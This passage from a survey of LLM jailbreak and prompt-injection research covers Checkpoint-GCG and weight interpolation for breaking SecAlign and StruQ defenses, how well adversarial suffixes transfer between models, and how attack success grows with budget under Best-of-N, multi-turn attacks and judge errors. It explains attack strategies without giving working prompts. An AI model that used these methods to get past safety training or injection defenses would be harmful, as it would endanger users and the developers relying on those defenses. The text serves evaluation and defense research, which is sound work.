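The cold search with equal steps was one long run, so if it got stuck early, the remaining steps would be wasted. Yang and colleagues also tried restarting from new random text whenever a search stalled, but only within 500 steps, and the success rate stayed at 6%. Dividing the full number of steps among many cold restarts would have been a tougher comparison. They did run three improved versions of GCG with the full number of steps, and these succeeded on 2% to 16% of samples. Self-transfer, which starts from a suffix that already worked on another sample, reached 16% in 500 steps.

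Part of the defenses' apparent strength came from a mistake in testing. The original evaluation reported success rates of 0% for SecAlign on Llama-3-8B and 15% for StruQ on Mistral. Yang and colleagues got 6% and 88% with the same attack and the same number of steps. They found that the original code optimized the suffix in one prompt format and tested it in another, which probably lowered its success rate. For StruQ on Mistral, this discrepancy hid far more vulnerability than the cold start did. (For StruQ on Llama-3-8B their own paper is inconsistent, giving the 500-step rate as 26% in one table and 42% in another.)

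Checkpoints also help BEAST, a different search algorithm that needs no gradients and keeps several candidate suffixes at once. On 20 samples with SecAlign-defended Llama-3-8B, BEAST never succeeded when it attacked the finished model directly, but succeeded on 80% when it went through the checkpoints.

In a real prompt injection, the attacker often doesn't know what the user will ask, so a suffix that works with only one prompt is of limited use. Yang and colleagues therefore also searched for universal suffixes, optimizing each on ten samples and testing it on 198 others. On the three SecAlign-defended models, these suffixes succeeded on 75.3% to 89.9% of the new samples, while suffixes from cold searches with the same number of steps succeeded on at most 3.5%. These results are stronger evidence than the tests on 20 or 50 samples, although each rate still describes a single suffix.

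### Why intermediate models help

Yang and colleagues explain the benefit with an approximation. Let f(s; θ) be the log-probability of the attacker's target when the prompt contains suffix s and the model has weights θ. Let ℓ be the loss that the defense's training minimizes and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. After one update,

$$f(s;\theta_{i+1}) \approx f(s;\theta_i) - \eta\,\nabla_\theta f(s;\theta_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_i)$$

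The training penalizes obedience to injected instructions, so the product of the two gradients is usually positive and the update makes the target less likely. But each update has only a small effect, which a few search steps can offset. An attacker who skips a hundred updates faces their combined effect at once, and the old suffix may hardly work. Yang and colleagues present this as a heuristic rather than a proof, because the best suffix need not change gradually.

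Their results for different selections of checkpoints fit this account. They ran this test on 20 samples with SecAlign-defended Llama-3-8B, whose training produced 898 checkpoints. With only the 64 checkpoints that had the largest training gradients, where the weights were changing most, the attack succeeded on every sample in half as many steps as with all 898. The success rate fell to 90% with 29 checkpoints, 45% with 12 and 20% with 5. More searching did not make up for wide gaps between checkpoints. With 19 evenly spaced checkpoints, the attack used an average of 4,676 steps, more than with all 898, and still succeeded on only 65% of samples.

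If continuation works as described, a suffix found on an intermediate model should already be partly effective on the final one. Yang and colleagues inserted the suffixes from successive checkpoints into prompts for the finished model and measured its attention. Suffixes from later checkpoints moved more attention from the user's request to the injected text. Most of the shift came from checkpoints 10 to 50, where the search also took most of its steps. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with jailbreaks, where a suffix's loss on the original model also fell as the suffix passed through weakened copies of that model.

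### Attackers without checkpoints

Attackers outside the company cannot run Checkpoint-GCG as described because they lack the developer's training checkpoints. This limits what the results show about present danger, but it does not weaken them as evidence about robustness. The checkpoints are needed only to find the suffix, which then works on the finished model for anyone who sends it. The 88% is therefore a valid lower bound on the share of samples that some suffix can break, though it doesn't measure how long an outsider would take to find one.

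An attacker can also construct substitutes for the checkpoints. If both the undefended and the defended model are public, the attacker can mix their weights:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{undefended}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{defended}}$$

Raising α from 0 to 1 in small steps gives a series of increasingly defended models. Yang and colleagues made 51 of them for Llama-3-8B and SecAlign. The attack succeeded on 18 of 20 samples (90%, 95% interval 69.9% to 97.2%) and averaged 1,205 steps. It took fewer steps than with most of their selections of real checkpoints, so having the checkpoints seems to give the developer little advantage over an outsider who has both sets of weights. Functional homotopy needs only one model, because the attacker makes the weaker versions by fine-tuning it.

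This answers the objection well for open models. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, an outsider can't mix its weights or attack fine-tuned copies step by step, and has to hope that a suffix from another model works. Yang and colleagues add that other researchers have since broken both defenses with more realistic attacks.

The tests with 20 samples give only rough figures. With the same selection of 102 checkpoints, the attack succeeded on all 20 samples used to compare selections but on 88% of the 50 in the main test. The interpolation result therefore shows that the method works without checkpoints, but not that it works as well as it does with them.

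The harmless target, "Hacked", also limits the conclusions because it is short, always the same and easy to judge. Yang and colleagues varied the injected instruction and the target phrase in another 20 samples, again on SecAlign-defended Llama-3-8B. Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on 80% of them and a cold search with the same number of steps on 15%, so the advantage doesn't depend on one word. These targets were still short phrases, not long harmful answers.

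The gain was much smaller for jailbreaks. The target was Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on a dataset with 2,000 examples of safe refusals, and the attack suffixes were only five tokens long. Under a keyword rule, the success rate was 68% with checkpoints and 56% from a cold start. On StrongREJECT, which grades from 0 to 1 how fully a response answers the harmful request, the average scores were 0.50 and 0.34. The cold search had 500 steps, and there was no comparison at equal total steps, so part of this gain may come from the checkpoint search running longer. Functional homotopy provides better evidence that continuation helps with jailbreaks.

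Developers can also train on the suffixes an audit finds. Yang and colleagues trained the SecAlign-defended Llama further on 30 samples containing Checkpoint-GCG suffixes, then attacked it again on 20 others. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 50%. Training on suffixes from cold GCG searches lowered it only to 85%, so the stronger attack also provided better training data. The training and the new attack used the same "Hacked" instruction.

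### Does an attack work on other models unchanged?

In a transfer attack, the attacker takes a suffix found on a surrogate model and sends it to the target unchanged, which requires only the ability to send text. Starting a search on the target from that suffix requires more access, because the attacker has to measure whether each change helps.

Yang and colleagues tried both with Meta-SecAlign-8B, a public model that combines the newer Llama-3.1-8B with an updated version of SecAlign. A universal suffix from SecAlign-defended Llama-3-8B succeeded on 63.9% of samples without any changes. Five steps of GCG on ten samples, starting from that suffix, raised its success rate on 198 others to 78.3%. Suffixes from cold searches on the surrogate scored 0%, and another 5,000 steps on the target did not help. Those suffixes had also failed on the surrogate, so their failure on the target is not evidence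 about transfer.

The two Llama models are closely related, and so are their defenses. Universal suffixes optimized on the defended Mistral and Qwen models worked well on those models but had a 0% success rate on Meta-SecAlign-8B. An evaluator who had used only those two surrogates would have found no weakness.

A suffix that fails unchanged may still be a useful starting point, as LeVi and colleagues found when they reused failed attacks within one model. There is little direct evidence that this also works across models. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), which tests whether defenses can stop a model from producing the word "purple", mentions that some earlier suffixes transferred to Llama-2-chat and were useful starting points for GCG on that model. It does not measure how much they helped.

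Attacks transfer between models much less broadly than many researchers once expected. In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco and reported that they also worked on others, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If that held generally, a modest amount of computation on a small open model would produce attacks on almost any chatbot. Within months, however, *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GCG suffixes from Vicuna-7B performed much worse on other models.

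The most thorough test is in Meade, Patel and Reddy's *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024). They repeated the searches on the model combinations that Zou and colleagues had found best, running each search for up to 24 hours, and tried three suffixes from each combination on 13 open models. Some models answer harmful requests without any attack, so Meade and colleagues measured how much adding a suffix raised the success rate. Transfer to Guanaco and MPT sometimes worked, but for Llama-2, Gemma and Starling the average increase was close to zero. Suffixes did not transfer between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B in either direction.

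The published version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), extends the result to BEAST and AutoDAN and softens the claim from "not universal" to "not consistently transferable". Meade and colleagues also reproduced part of the 2023 results. With the original settings and keyword judge, they got similar success rates on Guanaco, MPT and Vicuna. They reproduced transfer to GPT-3.5 too, but saw little on GPT-4. They attribute the different conclusions mainly to the wider range of models they tested. The 2023 measurements may therefore have been sound, and the mistake was to generalize beyond the models tested.

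Some of the suffixes may have failed to transfer because the search didn't find strong ones in the first place. On Llama-2-13B, suffixes optimized directly on the model raised the success rate by an average of only 4 percentage points. We would expect a suffix that barely works on the model it was made for to fail on others. So the experiments show that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes, but they don't rule out that such suffixes exist. Meade and colleagues make the same qualification.

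A correction to *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, the study behind the direction measure that LeVi and colleagues use, shows how wrongly assuming that attacks transfer can distort a measurement. In a comment on the study's announcement, *Jailbreak steering generalization* (Ball and Panickssery, 2024), a reader asked why adversarial suffixes succeeded only about 3% of the time on Vicuna-13B when Zou and colleagues had reported more than 95%. Panickssery replied that they had reused existing GCG suffixes without optimizing them for the model and the requests, "relying too much on the 'transferable' claim". They added results for suffixes optimized for each request, which were in line with other effective jailbreaks. Reading the 3% as a sign of robustness would have been a serious mistake, because Vicuna is one of the easiest models to attack.

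Jailbreak images have had the same problem. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) optimized images that made Meta's Chameleon model answer harmful requests. A single image worked on up to 72.5% of requests not used to optimize it, but the images did not work on other models. Success on new requests is therefore poor evidence that an attack will work on other models.

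### When transfer works

The target's training seems to matter a great deal. Meade and colleagues distinguish models that learned to refuse by imitating example answers from those trained by what they call preference optimization, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Imitation can produce a model that looks safe but is easy to attack. They trained one model on responses from Llama-2-7B, and it gave almost no harmful answers on five safety benchmarks. After 100 GCG steps, however, the suffixes had raised the success rate on this and the other imitation-trained models by at least 40 percentage points, but still had no effect on Llama-2-7B itself. Suffixes from other models also worked more often on imitation-trained models. The training method may not be the whole cause, because when Meade and colleagues trained a small 1.3-billion-parameter model both ways, the two versions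 were about equally easy to attack. They suggest that the amount of data and model size may also matter.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation inside the models. They generated 10,000 GCG suffixes each for Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, 100 for every request in JailbreakBench, and used smaller sets for Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. Three measures predicted whether a suffix would transfer, and all of them involve the refusal direction. One is how strongly the request points in that direction before the attacker adds a suffix. The others describe what the suffix changes. If v is the refusal direction, a the activations for the request alone and a′ the activations with the suffix, they are

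$$\text{push} = \langle a, v\rangle - \langle a', v\rangle, \qquad \text{orthogonal shift} = \lVert a'_{\perp} - a_{\perp} \rVert$$

where ⊥ marks the part of the activations at right angles to v. In two dimensions, suppose v is (1, 0) and a suffix moves the activations from (3, 1) to (1, 4). The push is 2, because the prompt has moved that far away from refusal, and the orthogonal shift is 3. Suffixes with larger values on both measures transferred more often, and requests that pointed less toward refusal were easier to break. The role of the orthogonal shift is further evidence that moving along a single direction does not fully explain why these attacks work.

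Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether suffixes transferred between them. This raises doubt about CRI, which groups requests by similarity. Grouping them by refusal direction might work better, but Ball and colleagues measured whether finished suffixes transfer, not how well they work as starting points.

Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes from Llama-3.2, the harder model to attack, worked on Qwen more often than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama. Continuation goes from weak models to strong ones, but it repairs the suffix at every stage, so an attack on a weak model may be a good start for a stronger target even if it would fail there unchanged. Attacks also don't always transfer from strong models to weak ones. Wang and colleagues found that many suffixes that worked on the original Llama-2 and Llama-3 failed on weakened copies they had made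 of the same models.

*Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* argues that optimized suffixes are inherently transferable, even when the search used only one model and one request. The results of Meade and colleagues count against this as a general rule for ordinary GCG. The claim is more plausible for searches that also suppress the model's internal refusal signal, because suppressing it is close to maximizing the push that Ball and colleagues measured.

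High transfer rates still appear in recent work. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) optimized ordinary GCG suffixes on Llama-2-7B and tested them on seven other models. The average success rate was 52.5%, with 79.0% on Mistral-7B, 44.8% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and only 5.8% on Gemma-7B. Suffixes optimized on Yi-1.5-9B succeeded on 86.5% of requests on Mistral but on 6.5% on Llama-2. Averaging over targets hides this asymmetry, which Ball and colleagues also found.

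These rates probably overstate the suffixes' effect. Xiao and colleagues place the suffixes in a prompt that also instructs the model to begin its response with the target opening, and that instruction may break some models by itself. They give no success rate for the prompt without a suffix. Subtracting that rate, as Meade and colleagues do, would show how much of the 52.5% comes from the transferred suffixes. The standard deviations in the table for Yi are also marked as placeholders.

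## How success rises with the attack budget

A better starting text makes each search step more effective, but an attacker can also increase the attack budget in several ways. A longer search keeps improving one suffix. More candidates per step give the search more options for each improvement. A restart abandons the current suffix and begins again, which helps when the search is stuck. With repeated sampling, the attacker sends many random variations of a request, or the same prompt many times, until a response complies. In a conversation, the attacker can also add turns and build on the model's earlier answers.

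The ASR-budget curve shows what the extra effort achieves. It plots ASR@B for every budget B, starting at one target call. Within a single run of an attack the curve never falls, because a request that yields within 10 calls has also yielded within 100. The curve also determines the average number of calls per request. If the attacker stops at the first success, or after B calls without one, that average is

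$$\text{average calls} = \sum_{b=0}^{B-1}\left(1-\mathrm{ASR@}b\right), \qquad \mathrm{ASR@}0 = 0$$

because call b + 1 takes place only for the requests that have resisted the first b calls. Two attacks can reach the same final success rate with very different numbers of calls.

### Why the curve flattens

If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If this held with the same p for every request in a test, evaluators could estimate p from a few attempts and calculate the success rate at any budget.

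Requests differ in difficulty, however, so the success rate is an average over many such curves:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k$$

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 on half of the requests and 0.001 on the other half, for an average of 0.0505. The last column shows what the simple formula predicts from that average.

| Attempts | Easy half | Hard half | True ASR | Prediction from the average |
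|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

The curve flattens because attacks succeed on the easy requests first. The first attempt on a randomly chosen request succeeds about 5% of the time. After 100 attempts per request, nearly all the remaining requests are hard, and the next attempt on one of them succeeds 0.1% of the time. A prediction based on the average success rate per attempt is too high whenever requests differ in difficulty and the budget exceeds one attempt. This is because (1 − p)^k, the probability that all k attempts fail, is convex in p, so its average over unequal requests is larger than its value at the average p.

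Applying the formula to each request separately leads to the opposite error. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts per request and estimates p as the share that succeed. For a hard request in the example, all 100 attempts fail about 90% of the time. The estimated p is then zero, and the formula predicts that no number of attempts will succeed. The evaluator would therefore predict a success rate of about 55% after 1,000 attempts, the same as after 100, although the true rate is 82%.

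Both calculations assume that attempts are independent. That is reasonable for repeated sampling, but not for GCG or multi-turn conversations, where each step builds on the one before. For those attacks, the evaluator has to measure how success rises with the budget.

### Best-of-N and its power law

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced Best-of-N, the best-known attack by repeated sampling. The attack makes small random changes to a request's spelling and capitalization, sends the result to the model, and repeats until a response complies or N attempts have failed. It needs no gradients or probabilities and doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones.

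On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time. Best-of-N, which randomly alters the request on each attempt, reached 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, so an evaluator who stopped at 100 would have found about half of the requests that succeeded within 10,000. The alterations matter as well as the repetition. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 altered attempts reached a success rate of 24%, 3.5 times the rate for 500 unaltered attempts.

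Hughes and colleagues found that the curves for many models approximately follow a power law:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N) \approx a\,N^{-b}$$

When the success rate is close to 1, the left side nearly equals the share of requests on which the attack still fails. Under the law, each tenfold increase in attempts then divides this share by the same factor.

The chance that every attempt at a single request fails falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. The overall failure rate can fall more slowly because requests differ in difficulty. After N attempts, most requests with p well above 1/N have succeeded, and most with p well below 1/N have not. The share of requests still failing is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/N. If that share shrinks as a power of 1/N, the overall failure rate follows a power law. This requires hard requests at every level of difficulty, some that succeed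 once in a hundred attempts, others once in a thousand, and so on. The example with two groups lacks this range, so its failures drop from 18% after 1,000 attempts to about 0.002% after 10,000, far faster than under a power law.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses this explanation for an exception in the Best-of-N results. On Llama 3 8B, failures fell faster than any power law because the attack succeeded on every request within the budget, leaving no tail of very hard requests.

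An attack's difficulty seems to depend partly on the request itself. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each one took and compared the rankings between models. The rank correlations were typically 0.6 to 0.8, but only 0.3 to 0.5 for a model defended with circuit breakers, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content. This defense therefore probably changes which requests are hard.

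### Predicting a large budget from a small one

If the curve has a regular shape, evaluators can measure its beginning and extrapolate. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after 10,000 text attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model the differences in difficulty directly. Their method, SABER, assumes that the probabilities p_i follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives, for large N,

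$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The exponent α depends on how many requests have probabilities near zero. To use the method, an evaluator makes n attempts on every request, estimates α from the number of successes on each, and extrapolates from the measured success rate:

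$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1 - \left(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n\right)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For example, if 60% of requests yield within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, a tenfold budget divides the remaining 40% by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, and the predicted rate is 84%. With α = 0.1 it would be only 68%. A small α therefore means slow growth. (The paper's text says the opposite at one point, but its formulas agree with this reading.)

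Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Applying the simple formula 1 − (1 − p)^k to each request separately gave an average error of 12.04 points. When the attack made random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the measured rate under one judge was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the simple formula predicted 77.2%. As expected from the earlier argument, the simple formula's predictions were too low, except in one saturated case where the prediction was exactly right.

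The same experiments show why the attack that leads after one attempt may not stay ahead. On GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes had a lower success rate at the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but a higher one by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the rates were 92.6% for random changes and 75.2% for ADV-LLM. If an attack succeeds often on some requests and almost never on others, its overall success rate starts high but levels off early.

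It is less clear that the Beta distribution is the right assumption, and a good fit in the measured range can't show that it is. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applies the method to an attack that succeeded on nearly every attempt for some requests but never succeeded in 100 attempts for a large share of them. A single Beta distribution did not fit, so the paper adds a group of requests with a success probability of exactly zero. With this group included, the predicted success rate levels off below 100% in the long run. But an attack with a success probability of 0.001 per attempt would also fail 100 times in a row about 90% of the time, so it is hard to distinguish very hard requests from impossible ones with this data.

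*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law itself. Biroli's model gives the probabilities an approximately log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution. The exponent then rises slowly with the number of attempts instead of staying constant. If so, a power law fitted to a small budget will tend to underpredict success at a large one, which would fit the low forecasts that Hughes and colleagues saw. Biroli also attributes reports of a sudden speed-up at very large budgets to the limited size of the test sets. A finite test set has a hardest request, and once only a few requests remain unbroken, the failure rate falls exponentially with further attempts. Most of Biroli's experiments add random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt and use open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so they provide only indirect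 evidence about text attacks on large commercial models.

Each of these methods extrapolates from the results of one attack on one set of requests. They give no information about how often another attack would succeed with the same budget.

### Rankings change with the budget

Researchers usually publish an attack with its own budget, so a higher success rate may only reflect more attempts. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, compared 11 black-box attacks at equal numbers of target calls. Every response from the target counts as a call, including refusals and the responses an attack collects while warming up. (They count calls to the attacker's own helper models separately.)

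TAP is an attack in which a language model writes a branching tree of prompts and drops the unpromising branches. On Llama-3.1-8B with 200 HarmBench requests, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N after five calls (60.5% against 43.5%), but Best-of-N had the higher rate after 100 calls (96.0% against 91.5%). TAP still used fewer calls on average, 16.2 against 27.4, because it succeeded early on many requests. Which attack is better therefore depends on whether the attacker can make five calls or a hundred.

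He et al. also report attack success rates on the 100 JailbreakBench requests, averaged over five models. The table shows five of the attacks. In ReNeLLM, a language model rewords the request and places it inside another task. Rainbow Teaming builds a varied archive of prompts.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
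| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

Of these five attacks, PAIR, the automatic rewriting attack, ranks third at five calls and last at 100. ReNeLLM leads at every budget.

Handwritten templates follow a different curve, which flattens once each template has been tried. CodeAttack has eight fixed templates, and the models in this test gave nearly deterministic answers, so repeating a template after the eighth call would add little. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single template succeeded on 62% of the HarmBench requests, more than Best-of-N or PAIR achieved in their first ten calls. Together, the eight templates averaged 90.7% across the five models.

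The averages also hide differences between models. With 100 calls per HarmBench request, Best-of-N beat TAP by 71.0% to 22.5% on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but lost to it by 54.5% to 85.0% on GPT-4o. When He and colleagues drew new random samples from the same requests, the curves kept their general shapes, but some attacks' uncertainty intervals overlapped at particular budgets. Those intervals leave out judge errors and variation between repeated runs, so small differences in rank are weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

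On newer models, the early part of the curve can be very low. With a stricter judge and at most 20 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 7% of requests on GPT-5, 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Averaged over the three models, its success rate was 1.7% after five calls, 4.3% after ten and 7.0% after 20. The rate grew roughly in proportion to the number of calls and showed no clear sign of flattening, so we can't tell from these results whether the curve would level off at 10% or at 90%.

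### Budgets in conversations

Attacks that extend over several turns have more ways to use a budget, because the attacker can continue a conversation, retry a turn, or start over with another plan. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five such attacks on 159 HarmBench requests under two budgets. The large one kept each attack's original settings and allowed up to 50 interactions with the target. The small one allowed ten interactions and three retries per turn, with no restarts. These are the success rates on GPT-5, first with each attack's own judge and then counting only successes that three judges all accepted:

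| Attack | Own judge, up to 50 | Own judge, up to 10 | Three judges, up to 50 | Three judges, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |

ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half with the smaller budget, and the rates for XTeaming and Chain of Attack also fell sharply. All three methods depend on abandoning a failing approach and trying another. The success rate of Crescendo, which leads a harmless conversation step by step toward the harmful request, hardly changed. On GPT-4o it even rose from 74.2% to 79.3% with the smaller budget. A larger budget can't make an otherwise identical run fail, so that rise must come from randomness or from other differences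 in the settings. Other differences of a few points in the table may have the same causes.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated whole conversations, comparing two ways of writing the prompts. Crescendo's method follows one fixed strategy with random variation, while XTeaming's uses a new strategy in each run. Crescendo's prompts reached a high success rate within a few runs, while XTeaming's improved more slowly but eventually caught up. An evaluator who allowed only two or three runs would have found a large difference that mostly disappears with more runs.

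### Long searches and several short ones

A search that follows gradients also has a long tail of hard requests. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let such a search run for as long as needed. In each round, the attack samples responses from the target model, picks the most harmful and relevant one as the new target opening, and improves the suffix for up to ten iterations. If it stalls, it draws more samples or lengthens the suffix. It eventually succeeded on all 100 AdvBench requests against each of 40 open models, taking 13.68 rounds on average.

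The number of rounds needed varied widely around the average. On MiMo-7B-RL, a model trained by reinforcement learning, the median request took two rounds and the hardest took 926. Xiu and colleagues limited the older attacks in their comparison to 300 iterations, equivalent to 30 rounds. On 30 of the 40 models, their own attack needed more than 30 rounds for at least one request, so a test with this limit would have counted the model as resistant to that request.

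The effect of a 30-round limit on the overall success rate depends on the model. On four commonly used models, the attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests within 30 rounds. On GPT-OSS-20B, the median request took 31 rounds, so the same limit would have cut the measured success rate from 100% to roughly 50%.

The comparison with older attacks is less informative about budgets. Within 300 iterations, I-GCG had the highest average success rate of the older attacks, 53.2%, compared with 98.8% for the new attack. But the new attack also draws and scores at least 30 responses per round, which the iteration count doesn't include, and it changes both the objective and the length of the search.

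A single long search may also be a poor use of a fixed budget. In the Checkpoint-GCG experiments, giving one cold search many more steps barely helped. Xiao and colleagues made ten GCG runs of 30 steps, then continued the four most promising suffixes for another 50 steps each, for a total of 500 steps. Compared with one 500-step run, this raised the success rate of a single suffix used on many requests from 43.7% to 78.7% on Llama-2-7B, and from 52.5% to 69.7% on average over seven other models.

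Part of this gain comes from a better way of choosing suffixes. Ordinary GCG picks the suffix with the lowest average loss, which a suffix can achieve by doing very well on easy requests. Xiao and colleagues also consider the loss on the harder half of the requests and the number of requests with a loss below a threshold. When they used the new rule to decide which runs to continue but chose the final suffix by average loss, the success rate on Llama-2 was 55.0%. Using the new rule for the final choice therefore accounts for 23.7 of the 35 points gained.

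Varying the number of short runs gives more direct evidence for dividing the budget. With the total fixed at 500 steps, several runs generally did better than one, and the benefit often peaked at around ten runs. With more runs, each promising suffix gets fewer additional steps. All the runs began from the same text and differed only in their random choices, so this experiment doesn't measure the benefit of using different starting texts.

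### False successes accumulate too

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model refuses everything, and the judge wrongly marks 2.3% of its responses as harmful, with independent errors. The chance of at least one false success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-0.023)^k$$

which is 21% after ten attempts and 90% after 100. The evaluator would report a success rate of 90% for a model that never complied. To keep the false rate below 5% over 100 attempts, the judge could be wrong on at most about one harmless response in 2,000. Over 10,000 attempts, the limit would be about one in 195,000.

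In practice, a judge's errors are probably not independent. If a judge errs mostly on the responses to a few requests, false successes accumulate more slowly, for the same reason that true ones do when requests differ in difficulty. But errors matter most on hard requests, where true successes are rare. With a true success probability of 0.001 and the same judge, only about 4% of the first reported successes would be real. The successes at the far end of the curve, where attacks on hard requests finally seem to succeed, therefore need the most checking.

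Judge errors affect several of the results above. SABER predicts success rates after 1,000 attempts, as scored by automatic judges. Feng and colleagues measured a rate of 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with another for random text changes on Llama-3.1-8B. An accurate prediction of the first number could still overstate how many requests the attack really broke. In the dynamic attack, Xiu and colleagues count a request as broken if the judge passes the response from any round. Even if the judge wrongly passed only 0.1% of harmless responses, the chance of a false success within 926 rounds would be about 60%. They checked a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand and found them consistent with their own, but a spot check can easily miss an error this rare.

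An evaluator can reduce the number of false successes by judging every reported success again. Hughes and colleagues first filtered out common types, such as very short responses and responses that merely repeat the request, and then reviewed the rest by hand. A false success can also lower the measured success rate, because the attack stops as soon as the judge reports a success. If a person later rejects that success, the remaining attempts are never made. In the Hughes results for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, this made the curves level off at large budgets and wrongly suggested a limit to the attack. The search should therefore resume after a rejected success.

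A second automatic judge is cheaper than a person. If two judges each independently misjudge 2.3% of harmless responses, both are wrong on only 0.05% of them, and the false success rate after 100 attempts falls from 90% to about 5%. However, judges often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement is likely to be smaller. Requiring agreement can also reject true successes when the judges define success differently. In the GPT-5 results of Zhang and colleagues, counting only successes that all three judges accepted reduced Foot-In-The-Door's success rate from 71.1% to 12.0% with the large budget. Some of the rejected responses were probably partial successes. The stricter rule also changed the ranking, with XTeaming first at both budgets.

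Running a successful prompt again shows how reliably it works. Hughes and colleagues sent each successful text prompt to the same model 100 more times. The average share of harmful responses ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A few failed repetitions therefore don't prove that the first success was false, since a prompt that works 15% of the time will fail ten times in a row about one time in five. With 100 repetitions the difference becomes clear, because such a prompt should produce about 15 harmful responses, while the judge in the example would wrongly flag only two or three responses to a useless prompt. But if the prompt tends to produce a kind of harmless response that the judge always misclassifies, repetition will reproduce the mistake, and only a different judge or a person can find it.

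## Counting what an attack costs

The attack budgets in these experiments come in different units, and equal numbers can stand for very different amounts of work. With GCG's original settings, a run of 500 steps tries 256,000 candidates, but with the settings of LeVi and colleagues it tries only 8,000. At least six units matter to an attacker:

| Unit | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
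| Search steps | How long one search has run | Candidates per step, model size, preparation |
| Target calls | How many responses the attacker needs from the target | Length of the responses, work done on other models |
| Attacker-model calls | How often a helper model writes or revises a prompt | Size of the helper, access to the target |
| FLOPs | Computation on all models together | Human work, quotas, whether the work can run in parallel |
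| Money | Hardware and access fees | Unpaid labor, the risk of losing an account |
| Expert hours | Human work on templates, settings and adaptation | Computation, and work that others have already published |

FLOPs (floating-point operations) are the additions and multiplications that a computer carries out. An attacker who rents hardware can convert FLOPs into money using the price of a GPU-hour. An attacker who uses a commercial model instead pays the provider's price, regardless of what the computation costs the provider.

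### Computation as a common unit

In computer security, the effort an attacker needs to break a system is called its work factor. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to jailbreaks. They imagine one model that complies immediately and another that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort to break.

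To put different attacks on one scale, they estimate the FLOPs of everything an attack runs. Processing text with a language model (a forward pass) costs about

$$C_{\text{fwd}} \approx 2NL$$

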